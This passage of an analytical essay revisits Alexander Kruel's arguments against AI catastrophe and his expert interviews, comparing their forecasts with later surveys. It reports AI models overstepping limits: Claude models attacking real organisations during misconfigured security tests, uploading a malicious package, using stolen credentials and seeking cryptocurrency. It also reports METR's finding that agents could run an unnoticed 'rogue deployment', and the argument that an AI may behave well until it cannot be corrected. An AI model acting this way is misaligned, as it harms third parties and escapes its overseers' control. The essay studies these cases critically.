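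His confidence that people would notice has held up less well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own without any human knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. METR was judging what the agents could do, and a few agents running unnoticed would be much less than a hidden Intel. But Kruel had considered even the first step implausible, because he expected the makers of an AI to watch its goals at all times.

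### Whether it would want to

Kruel thought that an AI would not be ambitious by default, just as it would not care about people by default. An AI told to compute digits of pi has no built-in reason to take over the universe to compute them as fast as possible, and he guessed that most such machines would "just bob up and down as slowly as possible". A paperclip maximizer could wait for paperclips to form by chance, unless its goal included speed. A catastrophe would require engineers who were skilled enough to build a machine capable of conquering the universe but forgot to limit the time, space and energy it could use.

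Kruel also considered a question-answering machine built by a company like Apple, which he thought would be harmless. Asked for 1 + 1, he argued, it would give a good answer in a reasonable time and stop. It would not use the world's resources to look for a contradiction in arithmetic, because no customer would pay for that. Pat Hayes, one of the experts Kruel interviewed, also pictured such a machine as harmless.

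The usual reply comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would share certain "basic drives", including self-preservation, self-improvement and resource acquisition, even if nobody programmed them in. A machine trying to compute as many digits of pi as it can will compute more of them with more hardware, and will stop if somebody switches it off. Kruel wrote that an AI would not care about being switched off unless its makers told it to care, but this is wrong for a machine that plans ahead and really maximizes something.

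A limit on the goal may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose an AI scores 1 if at least a thousand paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. Once it has made them and is 99.99 percent sure of the count, another check might raise its confidence to 99.999 percent. That would increase its expected score by only 0.00009, but any increase is enough to keep it checking. If its makers subtract 0.001 for each further hour of work, it stops. Kruel's limits on time and energy are therefore the right kind, and his question-answering machine has them. It is still unclear whether engineers would specify them correctly and whether the AI would keep them when it modified itself. One commenter added that people generally want machines to work as fast as they can, so companies would have little reason to build one that bobs up and down.

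Kruel later put more weight on a different argument, that each generation of software is better than the last at understanding what people mean and doing it. He saw no reason why this trend should suddenly reverse and produce a machine that understood people perfectly but did something catastrophic anyway. Rob Bensinger, who later worked for MIRI, gave the best-known answer to arguments of this kind in 2013. Bensinger wrote that a superintelligent AI would understand what its makers had meant but would act on the goals they had actually given it. They would have to write those goals while the AI was still too simple to understand an instruction like "be friendly", and they could not ask the finished superintelligence how to do it. Yudkowsky added that a trend like the one Kruel described could be misleading, because an AI has a reason to behave well until people can no longer correct it.

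Bensinger was imagining goals written by hand. Today's language models learn to understand instructions long before they are dangerous, so their makers can refer to ideas that the model already has. This removes part of the difficulty, but it does not guarantee that a model will act on what it understands, and Anthropic has examined some cases in which its models did not.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described how Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. It appeared nine days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis. In every case the prompt said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the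 test and left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack, and the engineers relied mainly on the supposed lack of internet access to limit it. Kruel had thought it far-fetched that capable engineers would forget to specify such limits.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. To complete its exercise, it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed the package to enter a security company's database. It needed a phone number to get an email account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. This is a very small-scale example of Omohundro's drive to acquire resources. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.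 Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

These models overstepped limits that a sensible person would have inferred, which gives some support to Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring. But each had instructions to break into something, worked alone, and pursued only its assigned exercise. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task. They were not attempting a takeover, which would require aims beyond their assignments, and nothing in the transcripts pointed to such aims. Newer models also did better in a simulated test modelled on the incidents, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action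 about 80 percent of the time, against about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Whether its makers could read its plans

If an AI did want to take over, Kruel expected its makers to find out by inspecting its algorithms. "Lying is no option if your algorithms are open to inspection," he wrote. He argued that an AI that improves itself needs to predict what the improved version will do. If it can, its makers can use the same methods to predict the AI. If it cannot, it has no assurance that its successor will keep its goals, and a rational AI would not take that risk.

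This assumed that an AI would be a program whose purposes people could read. Engineers write the code that trains a language model, but the resulting model is an enormous collection of numbers. They can print all of these numbers without learning what the model will do. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent, and can now detect some of what goes on inside a model while it works.

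Kruel was right that an AI is more open to inspection than a person, but inspection has not yet made an AI's intentions plain. For the September analysis, Anthropic's researchers had the models' written reasoning, could restart the models from any point with altered evidence, and could measure their internal activity. Yet the internal measurements gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5 may have been less sure that it was in a simulation than it wrote. In July the company had largely taken the models' statements at face value. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

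The first half of his dilemma also fails if an AI can help train a better model by the trial and error that engineers already use, without understanding how either model works. The second half is harder to dismiss, because an AI that cared about its goals would have good reason to hesitate before creating a successor it could not predict. For now, though, people decide when to train the next model, and they do so without being able to predict it either.

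## What AI researchers told Kruel

In 2010 Kruel asked why the experts were not alarmed, and in 2011 he began emailing them to find out. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects the interviews, which ran until 2013, along with Kruel's covering letter and his last set of questions. In the letter, Kruel said that he was neither a journalist nor an academic, and that he wanted to publish the answers on a "community blog" to estimate how aware academics were of risks from AI.

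Kruel mainly asked each expert for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of an AI that could match or beat people, "perhaps unevenly", in programming, engineering, mathematics and science, assuming no catastrophe halted progress. He also asked how likely such an AI was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, and how important it was to study the risks before anybody built one.

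Kruel asked researchers how likely it was that an AI able to modify itself would cause "human extinction within 100 years", given that the AI was "not provably non-dangerous". Their answers therefore assume that somebody builds such an AI. Nobody knew then how to prove a self-modifying AI safe, and nobody knows now, so practically all self-modifying AIs meet the condition.

Kruel asked LessWrong for suggestions twice and changed the questions both times. In earlier rounds he had called dangerous AI "badly done AI", which could suggest a botched job, and had set no time limit. He later added a limit of 100 years but did not say whether it started now or when the AI appeared. Suppose an expert thinks there is an even chance that AI will take more than a century to arrive, and a 10 percent chance that it will wipe out humanity soon after it does. The expert should answer 10 percent if the 100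 years start when the AI appears, and 5 percent if they start now.

### Dates and probabilities

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 experts, of whom 20 gave full numerical answers on timing. Their median years were 2025, 2035 and 2070 for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, did not calculate a median for extinction. It reports only that most respondents seemed to find extinction implausible, and supports this with a selection of answers that it calls arbitrary. Individual answers varied enormously:

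| Respondent | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Brandon Rohrer | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 | under 1% |
| Tim Finin | in 20 years | in 100 years | in 200 years | 0.001 |
| Pat Hayes | rejected the question | – | – | zero |

Rohrer, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, described his own figures as wild guesses. Several others gave estimates close to his and to those of Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. Peter Gacs put the chance of extinction near 1 percent, and Paul Cohen put it near zero. J. Storrs Hall could imagine extinction only if a military had made an AI part of a doomsday device and a rival called its bluff. Pei Wang did not think it made much sense to talk about probability here.

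Michael Dyer was far more pessimistic. He put the chance that humans would lose their dominance at 100 percent, and wrote that people would escape extinction only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them. His answer doesn't fit well in a table of extinction estimates because the 100 percent was for an outcome nearly as bad as extinction, not for extinction itself.

The researchers who gave low estimates also doubted that an AI could improve itself quickly. Finin gave one chance in 10,000 that a human-level AI would become massively superhuman within days, and one in 100 that it would do so within five years. Rohrer put it below 1 percent. Both rejected the institute's scenario at the same step as Kruel, but neither gave a calculation, which Kruel had demanded from the institute. One anonymous expert reasoned that many human-level minds had worked on AI for a long time without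 producing another human-level mind, so a human-level AI might not have much more luck at making itself smarter.

### Hayes's machine that only answers questions

Hayes, who dismissed the idea of extinction as "ludicrous", objected to the term "human-level". He thought intelligence had too many sides to be measured on a single scale like sea level. A self-driving car might be a far better driver than any person without being an artificial human. He also gave explosive self-improvement zero probability, arguing that a machine that learns becomes better informed but no more intelligent.

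He did not expect even a superintelligent machine to have friendly or unfriendly feelings toward people. He compared it to an unworldly boffin who wants to be left alone, answers people's questions and has no wish to change the world. It would have no lust for power unless somebody deliberately built it in, and as far as he knew nobody was trying to.

A LessWrong commenter replied that Hayes had described an unfriendly AI, which in the institute's vocabulary meant one indifferent to human beings rather than malicious. The commenter argued that if such an AI cared only about answering questions, it would try to get more computing power when it met one it could not yet answer. A hard enough question might lead it to turn everything within reach into hardware.

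The commenter was right about the word. The rest of the reply assumes a machine that will do anything to get the best possible answer, while Hayes seems to have meant one that does what it can and then waits for the next question. But Hayes also assumed that engineers would be content to build that kind of machine, and AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

### Legg and Schmidhuber

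Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, took the danger more seriously than most of the others. His range of 5 to 50 percent was for extinction within about a year of human-level AI, and he added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He still ranked AI as his top risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He was familiar with the institute's ideas and had won a $10,000 prize from its Canadian namesake for his work on the theory of superintelligent machines.

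His other answers partly supported Kruel's critiques. The researcher thought self-improvement might be very fast or might be impossible, because extra computing power could bring sharply diminishing returns. He expected the people who built a human-level AI to make it significantly superhuman themselves before it began improving itself. He wanted much more money for work on the risks, but warned that money alone was unlikely to help much and might make things worse.

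Legg also doubted that anyone could do much about safety in the abstract while researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and how an AGI would work. A commenter objected that people could study a whole class of designs and check that they were safe before building any of them. Legg worried that if mainstream researchers became concerned only late, companies and governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

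Jürgen Schmidhuber, another prominent AI researcher, was less clear about his position. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), he said the chance of AI wiping out humanity was "Low for the next few months." He thought there was a high chance that an AI would become massively superhuman within hours or days at some point in the next few decades, mostly because he thought some of his own group's work was close to achieving this.

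He was referring mainly to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. Before each change, it must prove that the change will increase its expected utility, taking into account the computation required. Schmidhuber proposed that it start with a method by Marcus Hutter that is nearly as fast as the fastest possible algorithm on large enough problems. But the method also requires a fixed amount of extra computation, whatever the problem's size, and commenters pointed out that this amount can be impossibly large. Searching every program a million bits long, for instance, would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates. The Gödel machine is good evidence that self-improvement is logically possible (P1 on Kruel's list), but hardly any evidence that it is economically feasible (P3).

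Schmidhuber also thought that any attempt to ensure that all AIs would be friendly was doomed. He expected that once somebody published code for a self-improving AI that would accept any goal, many users would give it many goals, some in conflict with human ones, and competition for resources would decide which AIs multiplied. This view counts against the Singularity Institute's hope of solving friendly AI, but it doesn't suggest that AI is safe. One commenter was shocked that Schmidhuber had not drawn the obvious conclusion that anyone who discovers how to write such code should not publish it.

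### How much the interviews can establish

Kruel chose whom to write to, and most of them had not replied when he published the Schmidhuber interview. Alongside the answers from Rohrer, Finin and Hayes, he printed 11 more replies from people who had declined or did not want their answers published. One, a roboticist, avoided speculation, and another's employer did not allow such interviews. A third supported asking experts for probabilities, but only experts on the subject in question, and did not claim to be one. A fourth thought the field was stuck until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein came along.

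The median dates leave out people who considered the question unanswerable. They also give a lot of weight to people trying to build AGI. MIRI compiled a dataset of 27 respondents, the 20 plus seven others who gave enough detail. AI Impacts classed 10 of the 27 as AGI researchers, 13 as other AI researchers, one as a futurist and three as none of these.

A commenter on the Schmidhuber interview described an earlier survey at an AGI conference, where forecasts clustered in the next few decades and then fell off rapidly. The commenter suspected that respondents thought their own approach had a good chance and that nobody would succeed if they failed. Someone else replied that people tend to expect AGI sooner the more of the literature they read. If either explanation is right, the median of 2035 was probably earlier than AI researchers at large would have given.

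Another reader thought that experts asked in 1960 would have predicted human-level AI for about 1980, and that taxi drivers might do better. The reply was that Kruel was surveying attitudes, not trying to establish the facts. That is the fairest way to read the interviews. They answered his 2010 question, since most of the experts who replied were not alarmed, but they did not show that these experts had studied the institute's argument and found it wrong. In his letter, Kruel offered further reading only to those who asked. One anonymous expert did know the institute, and considered its people highly intelligent but naïve about the nature of thinking.

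Some LessWrong members worried that the letters would do harm. A commenter warned early on that unsolicited criticism from a layman could put researchers off the subject when an academic book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom was forthcoming. A later critic approved of seeking outside views but wrote that Kruel did not understand the institute's claims and approached researchers "in a style that looks crankish", listing absurd-sounding ideas without connecting them. Another member found some of the questions "cringe-inducing" but several of the answers insightful.

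Kruel replied that he had never claimed to represent the institute, had asked it by email how to respond to researchers, and had seen Muehlhauser recommend the project to volunteers. He also argued that nobody could ask about this topic without sounding a little wacky. He said he could have told professors to read the Sequences, but they had no reason to think Yudkowsky knew something they did not. He could also have asked nobody and trusted Yudkowsky, which he was unwilling to do.

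The quarrel continued on the project's wiki page, *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, whose introduction for a time called the series "unreflective, poorly thought-out". According to the page's edit log, someone also added a complaint that Kruel had taken no care to avoid questions likely to provoke disdain. The next edit replaced the complaint with a note that LessWrong had been able to suggest improvements.

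Kruel's side of this argument was stronger. His letter was modest and clear, and he did consult people. But the critics had a point about the wording. In one version, he asked busy professors how likely a human-level AI "equipped with a 100 GB Internet connection" was to lead to superintelligence within hours. Readers who hadn't followed the LessWrong debate could hardly know why the connection mattered.

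The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines wrote in *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI* that Kruel's interview with Kristinn Thorisson and John Laird had helped to dispel concerns about AI.

### Later surveys

Later surveys had much larger samples and more careful wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier, the corresponding date had been 2060. This is a much more demanding standard than Kruel's, which an AI could meet with uneven ability in four fields.

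The format of the question mattered almost as much as the definition. Half the respondents were given probabilities and named the year by which they expected each to be reached, as Kruel's respondents had. Their 50 percent date was 17 years away, or about 2040. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their 50 percent date was 34 years away. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the answer moved to 2116, although the two should be nearly the same.

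The survey's answers on extinction differ greatly from those Kruel received. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The version closest to Kruel's, which told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, produced the 38 percent figure and a median estimate of 5 percent, several times the estimates of Rohrer, Finin and Gacs. The more direct versions also counted permanent and severe disempowerment, so Dyer's prediction of a certain loss of dominance would probably have qualified.

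Researchers had also become more open to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument for one was broadly correct, although the same group gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after reaching human level. Seventy percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, whereas Rohrer, Finin and Hayes had all answered no when Kruel asked them a similar question. But the newer respondents had not fully adopted the institute's view, since 55 percent thought that public concern about AI was due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

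The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used yet another definition of AGI, as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction.

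Those years leave out the 20 percent chance that it does not happen this century. With that chance included, the overall probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8). The experts' conditional forecast was 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50 percent around 2057, more than 20 years later than the median in Kruel's interviews.

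The panel's short-term forecasts suggest that it was too cautious. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos preview at 3.1 hours.

### The dates in December 2026

Kruel's median respondent gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 50 percent chance by 2035. By his definition, those dates now look late, if anything. AI is better than most professionals at mathematics and much of programming. Its abilities in laboratory science and engineering are less clear, but Kruel's question allowed for unevenness. If these abilities are enough to meet his definition, human-level AI arrived when the median respondent gave it little more than a 10 percent chance, and Rohrer and Finin gave it less than that. By the Forecasting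 Research Institute's definition, it has not arrived yet.

One researcher who answered Kruel in the comments on the Schmidhuber interview estimated that human-level AI would need three to seven more ideas as fundamental as information theory, and that such ideas arrived about once every 25 years. That makes 75 to 175 years, and the researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by 2150. A commenter asked why the rate should stay constant when the number of people working on hard problems was growing exponentially. The researcher also proposed a milestone, a program that could generate pictures of Manhattan streets realistic enough to fool people. The researcher thought this was "impossibly distant", but image generators could do it little more than a decade later.

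Legg has done better so far. At the end of 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. LessWrong readers later nominated Gato, a DeepMind model from 2022. By that measure, his prediction was two or three years too early. In 2023 he told TIME that he had first arrived at 2028 more than two decades earlier, after reading a book by Kurzweil, and had not changed his mind. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, had thought the forecast crazy, but in 2023 both came to expect human-level AI within five to 20 years. Legg also gave a 70 percent chance that by 2028 researchers would know how to make powerful AI behave as its makers intend.
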